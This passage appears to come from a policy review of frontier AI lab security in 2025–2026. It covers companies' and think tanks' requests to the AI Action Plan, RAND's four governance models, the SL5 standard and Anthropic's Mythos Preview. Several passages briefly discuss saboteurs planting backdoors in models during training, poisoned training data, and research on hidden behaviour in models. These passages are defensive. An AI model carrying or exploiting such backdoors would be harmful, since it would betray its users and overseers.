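Anthropic (2025) replied early, on 6 March, and gave the security of frontier labs a separate part of its submission. It argued that AI models are attractive to steal because they are worth billions of dollars and are made with computing power that export controls deny to certain countries. It said the theft of even one frontier model could significantly harm the whole system of controls. This is a good reason to connect lab security with export controls, though the thief would still need chips.

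The company asked the administration to:

- set up classified and unclassified channels through which labs and intelligence agencies could share information about attacks on labs and malicious use of models;
- have labs work regularly with American intelligence agencies and their Five Eyes partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) to monitor adversaries' AI capabilities;
- make intelligence about adversaries' AI development a top priority;
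- speed up security clearances for people in the industry;
- direct NIST to write new physical and cybersecurity standards for the clusters of chips that train and run models;
- direct NIST to write technical standards for confidential computing, to protect both weights and users' data;
- encourage better security through procurement requirements for systems that support federal deployments;
- have the Energy Department and the director of national intelligence study what security might become appropriate for highly agentic models, which can carry out long tasks on their own.

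Some of these requests depend on others, since a lab can't act on a classified warning if nobody there has clearance to read it. The two requests about monitoring adversaries would protect a lab only indirectly, by warning it that a rival had become more interested in its work or had suddenly caught up. The study of agentic models goes beyond theft, because Anthropic wanted it to cover both security and control of the models.

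Only the procurement requirements would have penalized a company for leaving its security unchanged. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that security rules in cloud companies' federal contracts would reach labs with no government customers. Its 2025 wording was narrower, covering "systems supporting federal government deployments". Under that wording, a lab could secure the copy of its model that it ran for the Defense Department and leave its research network as it was. A spy would then attack the research network, which might hold newer weights behind weaker defences.

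Elsewhere in the submission, Anthropic accepted the idea of a legal duty to test AI systems. It wrote that if there was evidence that these systems posed critical risks to national security, "developers like Anthropic" should have to test them for those risks. On lab security, Anthropic wanted the government to "partner with industry leaders" and proposed no equivalent duty, even if evidence of theft emerged.

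When the plan came out in July, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission, according to the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

### OpenAI's bargain

OpenAI's submission of 13 March, signed by Christopher Lehane, its vice-president for global affairs, filled all 15 pages. It has no separate section on lab security, and its security requests appear under the headings on state laws, exports and government use of AI (Lehane, 2025).

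Under the first heading, Lehane proposed a partnership between the government and AI companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would run it and act as a single "front door" to the federal agencies, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would help officials understand new capabilities and risks. In return they would get:

- classified intelligence about threats, including economic espionage by China;
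- an easier route to government contracts, including national security projects;
- strong protection for any information they shared;
- protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on "frontier model security".

Lehane gave California's SB 1047 as an example of the state rules. Governor Newsom had vetoed that bill six months earlier, but legislators in other states were writing their own, and Lehane cited a count of 781 state AI bills introduced that year. SB 1047 included a cybersecurity requirement, so an exemption from similar laws might also have freed labs from a legal duty to secure their weights.

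Lehane endorsed the general principle that developers should follow common-sense technical standards and be held accountable when they don't. The government would also coordinate standards for safeguarding frontier models. But under the proposal as written, labs would not have had to meet a security standard to get the exemption. A lab could have joined, received the intelligence, left its defences unchanged and still been exempt from a state law that required better ones. Lehane acknowledged that the exemption would need an act of Congress.

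OpenAI was more willing to consider security requirements for data centres abroad. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers for exports of AI chips. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but let many more countries into the top one. Data centres there might then have to follow rules for cybersecurity, staff vetting and the protection of model weights, avoid Chinese equipment, and stay under the control of companies from top-tier countries. A buyer in a second-tier country could get advanced chips if it met the same requirements and added safeguards against smuggling.

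These rules would also have applied to OpenAI if it put its models in such a data centre. An operator that refused to follow them could lose its supply of chips. Lehane described no equivalent for data centres in the United States, where spies could target the same weights.

The third group of requests was about selling to the government. A lab needs a facility clearance before it can work on classified projects, and Lehane complained that getting one can take a year or longer. FedRAMP approval for a cloud service took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the usual commercial checks. OpenAI wanted a faster route and suggested criteria such as a recent outside penetration test with every finding addressed. It also suggested letting agencies try new AI services before full approval, while the supplier followed FedRAMP's continuous monitoring rules.

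A faster process can still be rigorous, and OpenAI argued that there was no clear evidence that the longer wait protected government data better. But Anthropic wanted to use federal purchasing to raise security, while OpenAI mostly wanted to make purchasing easier.

### Google and the other large companies

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the government to share more information about threats, and called for joint research on data centre security, chip security and confidential computing. It asked for nothing aimed specifically at stolen weights, and these requests came closest. They appear in a section about government use of AI, after several pages on energy, copyright and patents. The response also asked for NIST to help develop guidelines for "responsible scaling and security protocols" and create voluntary tests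 for the most serious risks.

Google disagreed with Anthropic about procurement, saying federal agencies should avoid special purchasing requirements "just because a system includes AI components" and that any necessary guidelines should focus on risks particular to the use of AI. Anthropic's proposal could fit within that exception, because spies have more reason to target a cluster holding frontier weights than an office server. But Google generally preferred fewer requirements and wanted agencies to accept each other's approvals.

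Google also opposed laws that would make developers disclose too much, partly because a detailed disclosure could show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. This is a reasonable argument against publishing details of a lab's defences, but a weaker one against a confidential report to officials, like the one Biden's order had required.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a group working on how to secure frontier models, but its submission made no request about the theft of weights. It asked for research on measuring AI risks, international standards, voluntary testing by government experts and better sharing of information between agencies. A statement that six competitors all sign tends to be cautious, and this one is weak evidence of what each of them wanted individually. Anthropic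 had filed its own eight requests a week earlier.

PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* briefly summarises several other companies' submissions. Microsoft wanted more power for data centres, access to public data, workforce training and stronger cybersecurity. Amazon's main points included energy, international standards and government use of AI. Meta urged the administration to resist pressure to restrict open models, because authoritarian countries would supply them instead, and recommended that agencies use such models themselves. In these summaries, none of the three companies asks for help protecting a lab. But PYMNTS also omits the lab-security section of Anthropic's submission, so the other companies may have raised lab security too.

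CrowdStrike called for robust protection of AI systems and their training data. It sells cybersecurity software, so it would probably have gained business from such protection.

### Model weights as an export

Some respondents addressed whether the United States should restrict exports of model weights, as it does with advanced chips. Anthropic asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", without saying which. Axios (2025) reported that IBM wanted the State Department to focus on hardware controls, "not AI model weights". Lehane wrote that controls on weights, "if any", should protect American intellectual property without making it harder for American models to compete with Chinese ones.

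An export restriction can help security by keeping copies of model weights out of badly protected places abroad, but it does nothing to secure the copies held in California. If it applied to published weights, it would hurt companies such as Meta and IBM, which release models for download, far more than Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed. Anthropic's submission does not make clear whether the company wanted that.

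The companies expressed concern about Chinese competition throughout their submissions. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Lehane wrote that R1 showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* was sceptical, noting that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before the company was well known. This is a good reason to judge each proposal by what it would do. R1 alone is weak evidence about whether a lab needs better security, since DeepSeek could have built it without stealing anyone's weights.

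### Two institutes and the upper security levels

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) called for NIST to write security standards for model weights equivalent to SL4 and SL5 on RAND's scale, which would mean protection against states. The institute, a research non-profit, also wanted standards for algorithms and training data, and research into the technology labs would need to reach those levels.

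It also wanted the government to designate AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector, which the Department of Homeland Security would be responsible for assisting. Developers would get classified briefings and a trial programme for sharing information about attacks, perhaps modelled on one the Energy Department runs. Intelligence agencies would give priority to finding out which states were targeting the industry.

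The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy focused more on sabotage than the developers did. It proposed expanding TrojAI, an intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, and paying teams to attack models at every stage from training to use. It argued that the state should be involved because foreign operations might overwhelm "even the most well-resourced companies", and because only governments have the necessary intelligence and legal powers. RAND had reached a similar view about SL5.

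The proposal was ambitious, but it called for a partnership in which NIST would write the standards and companies would not have to follow them. The standards could still matter later, because a legislator or procurement officer who wants to require SL4 needs a document that defines it.

The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank that wants the United States to build and innovate faster, argued that developers were spending too little on security because they were racing each other. It called this a market failure, since a company that protected itself against China's best hackers risked falling behind. Aschenbrenner had made much the same argument in *Situational Awareness*, but the institute did not conclude, as he had, that the state should take charge of the research.

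It suggested that the government create "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts if they made security commitments. Officials would speed up permits, help finance power plants and use the Defense Production Act to move data centres up the queue for scarce equipment such as gas turbines.

The Institute for Progress proposed that security at the most advanced sites start with existing rules, including the Defense Department's highest certification for contractors and FedRAMP's requirements for its most sensitive systems. It didn't think these were enough against the best attackers, so it also wanted the government to help the builders directly with design, staff screening, supply chains and test attacks.

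A company's decision to accept would depend on how the help compared with the burden of the security requirements. If strict security delayed a lab's research by three months a year, but a place in a zone let it open its next cluster a year sooner, the lab would benefit overall and might want the requirements even if its rivals refused them. If the zone saved only a few weeks, the lab would do better to build elsewhere and keep its existing security.

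The companies' own submissions suggest that the offer could be powerful. Lehane wrote that a new transmission line can take ten years or more. Anthropic expected training a single frontier model to require about 5 gigawatts by 2027, the minimum size for a zone. If that forecast were right and other sites remained slow to build, the leading labs could hardly decline, and the condition would work much like a mandate for them, though smaller companies could ignore it.

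The think tank also wanted the Defense Department to build and operate a pilot AI cluster at SL4. It said that no AI training data centre had reached that level, and that existing data centres for classified work were not designed for the speed and scale that AI needs. The pilot would show companies what SL4 costs and which measures slow researchers down, and could test equipment that no lab wanted to be the first to rely on.

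The Institute for Progress said that confidential computing on Nvidia's latest chips worked for a rack of servers but was not yet robust enough to protect a whole cluster. It added that advanced chips were vulnerable to physical attacks and to spies who measured their electromagnetic emissions. The institute proposed a prize for tamper-resistant enclosures that didn't slow the chips much.

The institute also wanted a research programme on formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification. Experts had needed five years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system, but the institute thought AI could make such work practical on a large scale. It cited a DeepSeek model that had more than doubled earlier systems' success rates on tests of mathematical verification.

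| Organisation | Security request | Place on the scale of government roles | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intelligence channels, faster clearances, NIST standards for clusters and confidential computing, procurement requirements | Partnership, with a procurement condition | One stolen model could undermine export controls |
| OpenAI (Lehane) | Classified threat intelligence and faster facility clearances; possible security rules for data centres abroad | Voluntary partnership at home; conditions on chip exports abroad | Chinese espionage, and a narrowing American lead |
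| Google | More threat sharing; joint research on data centres, chips and confidential computing | Partnership | Threats to AI systems, and attackers' use of AI |
| Frontier Model Forum | None on theft of weights; asked for testing and standards | None stated for lab security | None stated for lab security |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | NIST standards at SL4 and SL5, critical infrastructure status, classified briefings, research on sabotage | Partnership | Foreign states may be too strong for any company alone |
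| Institute for Progress | Security commitments in return for help with building; a pilot SL4 cluster | Condition on federal help, similar to a procurement condition | Competition leads companies to spend too little on security |

### Who would have borne the cost?

Most of the measures the developers requested would have required little money or work from them. The government would collect the intelligence, process the clearances, write the standards and pay for at least part of the research. Staff applying for clearances would still have to be investigated, and a firm with a facility clearance has to protect classified material under government rules. But a facility clearance lets a lab compete for classified contracts, which was the reason OpenAI gave for wanting one.

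Confidential computing had the widest support. Anthropic, Google and both institutes wanted the government to help develop it or write standards for it. It appeals to labs because the hardware provides most of the protection, and they can also sell it to customers who want to protect their own data. RAND's experts had disagreed most about measures that would slow research or restrict collaboration. The developers didn't ask the government to impose any of those measures on their American labs, though they could adopt them without its permission.

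Several proposals would have burdened competitors more than the companies proposing them. OpenAI's suggested criteria for faster FedRAMP approval included American incorporation, a facility clearance and a model among the top 20 in a recognised ranking. A start-up with excellent security but a modest model could have met only the first. The suggested ban on Chinese equipment would have hurt Huawei, which competes with American chipmakers to supply data centres. Anthropic's procurement requirements might have been easier for Anthropic to meet than for a less careful rival, though Anthropic would also have had to follow them. Those requirements could also raise security in the federal market, whatever the company's motives.

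Companies' interests also differ on export restrictions, since a closed developer loses little if the government restricts published weights. All the large companies gain if Congress overrides state laws, because a single national rule would be simpler to follow than fifty state ones. Google wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models, and PYMNTS reports that Meta also complained about conflicting state laws. But a national rule that only invited companies to cooperate would leave nobody with a duty to keep spies out.

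OpenAI asked the government to use the Defense Production Act to get gas turbines and other scarce equipment to data centres sooner, and Anthropic asked for faster permits and the use of federal land. Neither company offered to meet security requirements in exchange. The Institute for Progress proposed the clearest trade, supporting the same kinds of help but with security requirements attached.

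Anthropic argued that cheap power was a security measure, because American companies that couldn't get enough electricity at home might train models or store weights in authoritarian countries that offered it. The authorities or local spies there could then access the models or weights. The risk is real, but a company can also avoid it by choosing a safer country. More power stations at home would not make a poorly secured American data centre harder to break into.

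None of the developers' requests would have placed a binding security duty on the labs. Anthropic came closest, proposing requirements only for companies that sold to the government. The Institute for Progress proposed binding security commitments only for companies that accepted federal help, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed demanding standards but no penalty for ignoring them. The administration's hostility to regulation may partly explain this. An organisation that privately favoured a mandate could have asked for standards first, hoping that a later Congress would make them binding.

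The proposals also rest on different beliefs about why labs are insecure. If labs lack information and expertise, then intelligence briefings, clearances and good standards should help a great deal. RAND's finding that labs would probably need help from security agencies to reach SL5 supports this view. But more briefings will change little if labs know what to do and put it off because it slows them down. The former OpenAI researcher described this second problem to Gladstone, saying that managers had left two serious flaws unfixed for months. The main remedy in the developers' submissions was Anthropic's procurement requirement, which a lab could meet on its government systems while leaving its research network exposed.

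## July to December 2025: the AI Action Plan and detailed designs

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, offering the labs some of the help they had requested in March and requiring nothing in return. People at or close to RAND produced two more detailed designs, both of which left open the option of making security compulsory.

### What the plan offered

The passage closest to lab security in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends only that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to "enable the private sector to actively protect AI innovations from security risks", including hackers and insiders. The White House set no security level, deadline or budget for this work. "AI innovations" could cover both model weights and algorithmic insights, but the passage mentions neither.

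The White House was more demanding about data centres for military and intelligence use. These had to be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which are roughly the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. Defense and intelligence officials, the National Security Council and NIST would work with industry to write technical standards for them. A lab could use the same standards for its own buildings, but the plan didn't require it to.

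Under the plan, Homeland Security would also set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), where companies and agencies could warn each other about threats. It was intended for critical infrastructure sectors, such as electricity and water, so its value to the labs would depend on whether they took part. Agencies would also tell companies about flaws they found in AI systems, and intelligence officers would collect more information on foreign frontier projects.

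The plan created no duties, so it was a partnership. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that it was not formally binding even on federal agencies, let alone on companies. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, likewise called the plan's key proposals "just that — proposals".

The administration did not make federal contracts or research money conditional on protecting model weights, although it was willing to impose such conditions for other purposes. It wanted agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias". It also wanted institutions with federal research money to get synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it wanted this requirement enforced rather than left to voluntary promises.

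State governments also had some reason to hesitate. The White House wanted agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, and to limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. It said it would not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but a legislator drafting a security mandate could not know whether officials would consider it prudent.

### Anthropic's welcome and Arnold's objection

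Anthropic welcomed the plan on the day it came out, including its emphasis on "security coordination" and on CAISI's testing. It was disappointed on two other points. It wanted a national standard requiring leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests and their models' capabilities, and a reversal of the administration's recent decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China. Neither change would have required labs to protect their weights better.

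In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argued that a company cannot defend itself against a determined state, and that telling the public about safety tests does nothing to stop spies. He was an unusual advocate for more government secrecy, because he had written at length about its harms. He also worried that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months.

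Arnold proposed three tiers of regulation:

- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, apart from minimal disclosure.
- Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish information and run safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms.
- High-risk models would need data centres that the government audits, staff with federal clearances, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets.

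The top tier is a demanding mandate that would depend partly on traits such as strategic planning and whether a model keeps pursuing its goals when someone tries to interfere. These are much harder to measure than computing power. Clearances would also be a problem, because they normally require American citizenship and the labs rely heavily on researchers born abroad. Arnold hoped companies would accept the rules if the government shared the cost.

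Most of Arnold's evidence about weak security at the labs came from Gladstone's April report, so his article doesn't independently confirm the report. He also cited a former FBI director's statement that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours. That figure indicates the general level of Chinese spying, not how often it succeeded against AI companies.

The bill Arnold endorsed was much milder than his own proposal. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a voluntary "playbook" on vulnerabilities, threat detection and defences for highly sensitive AI systems. Arnold called the bill a critical first step, and it might be one, since someone would have to write down what military-grade security involves before a regulator could enforce it.

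### A sprint to SL5

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Sella Nevo for the Institute for Progress, proposed developing the tools for SL5 before deciding whether to use them. Nevo, who had led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, called the aim "optionality": the government and the labs could quickly raise a model's protection to SL5 if it turned out to be vital to national security, but nobody would have to work under SL5's restrictions until then.

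The programme would take two to three years. The National Security Council and the White House science office would lead it and coordinate the agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Nevo thought each measure was worth taking even without a central programme.

| Area | Main measures | Responsible bodies |
|---|---|---|
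| Software | Audit the labs' code; rewrite insecure parts automatically; prove mathematically that critical software works as specified | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| Hardware | Share the government's anti-tamper technology; develop clusters that resist physical attacks; trace components from factory to data centre | CISA or CAISI for testing; National Science Foundation and DARPA for research; Commerce Department for supply chains |
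| Personnel | Screen people with sensitive access; prevent any one person from copying or changing weights; help staff who receive threats | CISA, CAISI, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Facilities | Study feasibility; build small pilot sites, then full-scale SL5 data centres | CAISI, Defense Department, Energy Department |
| Cross-asset support | Attack important systems every quarter to test them; collect and share intelligence on threats | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies |

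Nevo gave no total budget, but the full-scale data centres alone would cost tens of billions of dollars. At $30 billion, they would cost a tenth of what the biggest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. The government would own the data centres, and public-private partnerships would run them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The programme would be a government-run project only if officials also chose what to train there.

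The pilot sites would be much smaller and run models but not do the main part of their training. They could serve government customers in normal times and house a model in an emergency, if a lab discovered after training that the model needed exceptional protection.

The argument for starting early is that the tools take a long time to develop. If they take two and a half years and a strategically important model appears at the start of 2028, a programme that began in mid-2025 would finish just in time. If the government waited until the model appeared, the tools would arrive in mid-2030, and spies would have had more than two years to steal the model. Even the early start would be too late if the work took five years, as RAND had thought possible in 2024.

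An option like this is more useful for protecting weights than algorithmic insights. A lab can move a newly trained model to a secure site, but it can't recover methods that its researchers have already leaked. Moving the model also wouldn't remove a backdoor a saboteur planted during training. To prevent leaks or sabotage, a lab would have to tighten security before anyone knew how important the model was.

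Nevo was right that developing the SL5 tools need not slow AI research, but using them probably would. Like the Institute for Progress in March, he expected competition to make companies underinvest in security. He added that if a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security, which is too low to stop organised criminals, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Companies with these incentives might not use the SL5 tools.

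Nevo therefore left open whether the government should require, reward or merely permit their use. Most of the sprint is a partnership, but he described it as mandatory for labs to fix critical flaws quickly after the government's test attacks. That part would be a mandate if labs could not refuse the tests.

### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch and colleagues examined how American industries already enforce security standards and used the lessons to design four approaches for AI. They counted seven regimes, but their overview lists the eight below, and their detailed comparison leaves out FedRAMP.

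| Regime | Who must protect what | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards | Chemical sites, against theft and sabotage | Government |
| Nuclear regulation under the Atomic Energy Act | Operators of nuclear power plants | Government |
| Critical infrastructure standards of NERC, an electricity industry body | Companies that run the main power grid | Industry and government |
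| Payment card standard | Merchants, banks and payment processors, for card data | Industry |
| HIPAA | Health care providers and insurers, for patient data | Government |
| National Industrial Security Program | Contractors with classified information | Government |
| Defence procurement clause on cybersecurity | Defence contractors with sensitive information | Government |
| FedRAMP | Cloud companies that serve federal agencies | Government |

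The regimes were created for different reasons. Regulators feared catastrophe at nuclear plants and chemical sites, and more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of the chemical sites. On the power grid, one careless company could cause trouble for the rest. Other rules protect patients' records or the government's own information. Frontier AI has something in common with all of these cases, but Mitch and colleagues noted that there was little precedent for a private AI company's poor security causing serious harm to society.

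They concluded that a working regime needs a capable body to lead it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. They give examples of what happens when one of these is weak.

HIPAA's regulator was too small for its job. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point only 60 investigators remained, while complaints and breaches rose. FedRAMP approved cloud services so slowly that some agencies used unapproved ones. NERC had standards but no legal power to impose them, and some companies didn't fully follow them until Congress provided for penalties in 2005. Congress let the chemical programme's authority expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce its rules.

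The two main kinds of requirement are prescriptive and flexible. A prescriptive rule might order every chemical site to build a fence. This is easy to check, but makes little sense for a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus. A flexible rule might only require the university to keep intruders away from the chemicals, so it could lock the building instead. Flexible rules take more skill to enforce, because an inspector has to judge whether each plan is good enough. They also burden small companies that have no security team to write a plan.

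The evidence on verification is a good reason to doubt voluntary promises. The Defense Department initially let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found basic failures, including missing multifactor authentication. The department later required many contractors to pass an outside assessment. Outside assessments can also miss problems. Researchers found that some scanners used to certify payment companies did not reliably detect known flaws.

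To enforce the rules, regulators can fine a company, take away a licence or contract, or publicise its failure. Usually, they first give the company a plan and a deadline to fix the problem, and keep penalties for serious or repeated violations. Mitch and colleagues also recommended adjusting the rules to each company's risk and resources, and consulting the companies that would have to follow them.

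### Four ways to govern lab security

The strictest of RAND's four models is a set of government-enforced standards. Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator within the Commerce Department and sort models by the computing power used to train them. Above 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need a security plan against state attackers, regular audits and test attacks by government experts. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶, it would have to meet basic controls and pass a yearly audit. Developers below 10²³ would have to register their models and certify that they met the basic controls. The table of tiers gives no lower limit for this last group, so a literal reading could include a student's small experiment.

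All covered labs would report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines for the worst violations might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a suggested cap of 2% of annual revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days. The regulator's power to halt training would therefore probably worry a large lab more than the fines.

Under the second model, federal agencies could use AI only from developers with a security authorisation. The White House budget office could introduce this as an extension of FedRAMP without a new law. An outside assessor would check the developer, and the required security level would depend on how the government used the model. Analysing personnel records might require SL1 to SL3, while military decisions or top-secret intelligence would require SL5. The government could suspend or revoke the authorisation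 if a developer failed to fix problems.

This approach would also address a weakness in Anthropic's March request for security requirements on systems that support federal deployments. Mitch and colleagues pointed out that a developer could already offer its model through an approved cloud service without applying all the same controls to the systems it used to build the model. They wanted the authorisation to cover development too, because a saboteur could tamper with a model before any agency received it.

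In the third model, an industry consortium would write standards, send independent auditors and publish a list of certified developers. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its decisions. The consortium's strongest penalty would be to publicly withdraw a member's certificate. Competing labs might be reluctant to give it even that power, and a lab that disliked the rules could stay out.

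The fourth is voluntary collaboration without common enforceable rules. NIST would write missing standards, agencies would share intelligence, and the government would help with testing and staff checks. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's lower and middle security levels with existing standards and found that the standards did not fully cover some of them, including limits on how quickly data can leave a system that holds model weights.

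Labs may struggle to buy security tests as long or as well informed as those the government could run. CISA's team once spent about eight months attacking a federal agency's network, whereas commercial tests usually last two or three months. Some government teams also know from classified intelligence how Chinese and Russian hackers work. But CISA had lost some of its testers to spending cuts in early 2025. Labs might also hesitate to let the government into their networks, so Mitch and colleagues suggested starting with exercises in which both sides worked openly together.

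They considered two ways to check staff. The government could give researchers full clearances, which would exclude foreign citizens, or it could check people for ties to foreign intelligence services and let the lab decide what to do with the results. These checks could cover foreign citizens but would need new legal authority.

RAND rated the four models on security, the likelihood that companies would comply, and the burden on industry. RAND gave higher ratings to models that burden industry less, but the last column here reverses that scale, so a higher rating means a heavier burden.

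| Model | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments by Mitch and colleagues, who had too little public data on companies' actual security to say which existing regimes worked best. They interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked at AI labs, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. Nobody has tried any of the first three models on AI developers. They rate the burden of industry certification as low here but describe it as moderate elsewhere in their report.

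The security ratings also reflect both how strict the rules are and how many companies they cover. The second model could be stricter for a single lab with top-secret contracts, because it would require SL5 for the most sensitive government work, while the standards in the first would generally aim for SL3 and SL4. The first still rates higher because it would apply to every high-risk developer.

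### Why RAND did not choose

Mitch and colleagues left the choice to policymakers because it depends on how much harm policymakers expect from a stolen or sabotaged model, and how much of that harm they think companies already have reason to prevent.

Suppose a security upgrade costs $300 million and reduces the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion and the public $20 billion, the upgrade saves the company $100 million on average, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. But the upgrade saves the company and the public $2.1 billion in total, which is a good argument for a mandate. If the public would lose only $1 billion, the total saving is $200 million and the upgrade isn't worth its price. If the company would lose $5 billion, the upgrade saves it $500 million, and it should buy the upgrade even without a mandate.

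These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for frontier AI. People who expect a stolen model to help terrorists build a biological weapon will put the public's loss far above $20 billion, while those who think published models will soon be just as capable will put it much lower. Competition between labs could also justify a rule for all of them, even if the company bore most of the loss from a theft.

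The White House had chosen what RAND considered the lightest approach. Mitch and colleagues noted that several of the Action Plan's ideas, including the AI-ISAC, matched their recommendations for voluntary collaboration, which they expected to achieve the least security. That choice makes sense if officials thought companies had enough reason to protect themselves, or that stricter rules would do the country more harm by reducing innovation than good by preventing thefts.

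It also depends on how well the government would carry out its role. Someone who expects catastrophic harm might support strict standards in principle but doubt that a new regulator could hire enough experts to enforce them, especially given what happened with HIPAA. The federal authorisation model would need fewer experts because it would cover only companies that wanted to sell to the government.

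## January to June 2026: new standards, the Mythos model and a voluntary order

In the first half of 2026 the SL5 Task Force and RAND both published detailed work on what it would take to protect a lab from a state. In April a new Anthropic model convinced many officials that AI could be a serious hacking threat. The government responded in June with a voluntary programme, and ten days later with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

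### A first draft of SL5

Thiergart and colleagues completed the first version of the SL5 standard in March. They mainly had in mind a lab close to automating its own research, where models would be worth more for the discoveries they made inside the company than as a service sold to customers. The task force wants a lab to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, an aim that resembles the "optionality" Nevo proposed in 2025. It does not expect labs to work under the standard yet.

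A lab at SL5 would do its training, experiments and internal work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights would stay in single-site "weight enclaves" that run only tested and cryptographically signed code. Anything too large for an enclave's limit on outgoing data would have to travel on encrypted drives.

The rule about drives could change how labs train models. Some training runs are spread over several data centres, which constantly exchange updates. Under a data-transfer limit strict enough to stop theft of the weights, large updates could take months to send, so a courier would be much faster. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning might work with one delivery a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that training across several sites may be impossible. They have asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance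 links could be safe enough to justify relaxing the rule.

AI chips would have to protect a model even if an attacker controlled the computer around them or had physical access to the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short of this because they depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial suppliers still do not design their products to resist physical attacks. A lab can't fix this itself and has to persuade the chipmaker years in advance, while the next design can still change.

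The draft also requires labs to hold all outside data in isolation until software and people have checked it for poisoned content. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can reliably detect such content if a sophisticated attacker made it, so a lab could comply in full and still train on poisoned data. The draft therefore requires labs to invest in research on the problem.

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but may not endorse all of it. The draft is written for companies that want to reach SL5, and it makes the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager responsible for certifying that a building complies. A government that wanted to impose the standard would need outside inspectors, given what happened when the Defense Department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity.

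### Dividing up what researchers know

A lab can keep its model weights in an enclave, but its researchers still know how it trains its models when they leave work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain algorithmic insights. The experts they consulted thought that many of the methods involving people, such as getting an employee to talk, were highly feasible even for amateurs. By contrast, amateurs have little chance of success with most of the ways to steal weights.

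RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, giving people only the information they need for their work. Suppose a lab has 300 researchers and ten important methods. A spy needs only one recruit to get all ten methods if every researcher knows them, but needs ten recruits if the lab confines each method to a separate team of 30. The drawback is that a researcher who might have seen how to combine two of the methods never learns about one of them.

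Compartments begin at level 2 of RAND's five-level scale for insights and become stricter at each higher level. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice that labs may already follow, and they add little work. Level 3 adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme to detect insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers. RAND thought an ordinary company could probably manage all of this.

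At Levels 4 and 5, researchers would work in isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, be vetted to government standards, and accept limits on their communications. RAND expected these measures to slow research more than equivalent protection for weights would, because they affect people's conversations and documents as well as servers. It thought some might be impossible without government help.

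A lab that wants to protect its insights also has to protect its weights, because anyone with the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. RAND did not judge which insights deserve the higher levels. That decision is difficult for a lab because preparing the buildings and vetting may take years, and competitors may have discovered the same methods by then.

### A model too good at hacking to release

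In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too capable at hacking to release to the public. Its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. According to PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft*, Anthropic announced on 22 May that the model had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

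This gave lab security a more immediate purpose. Anthropic could give defenders a head start only while it controlled the weights. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights could look for the same 10,000 flaws and exploit them before anyone had installed the patches.

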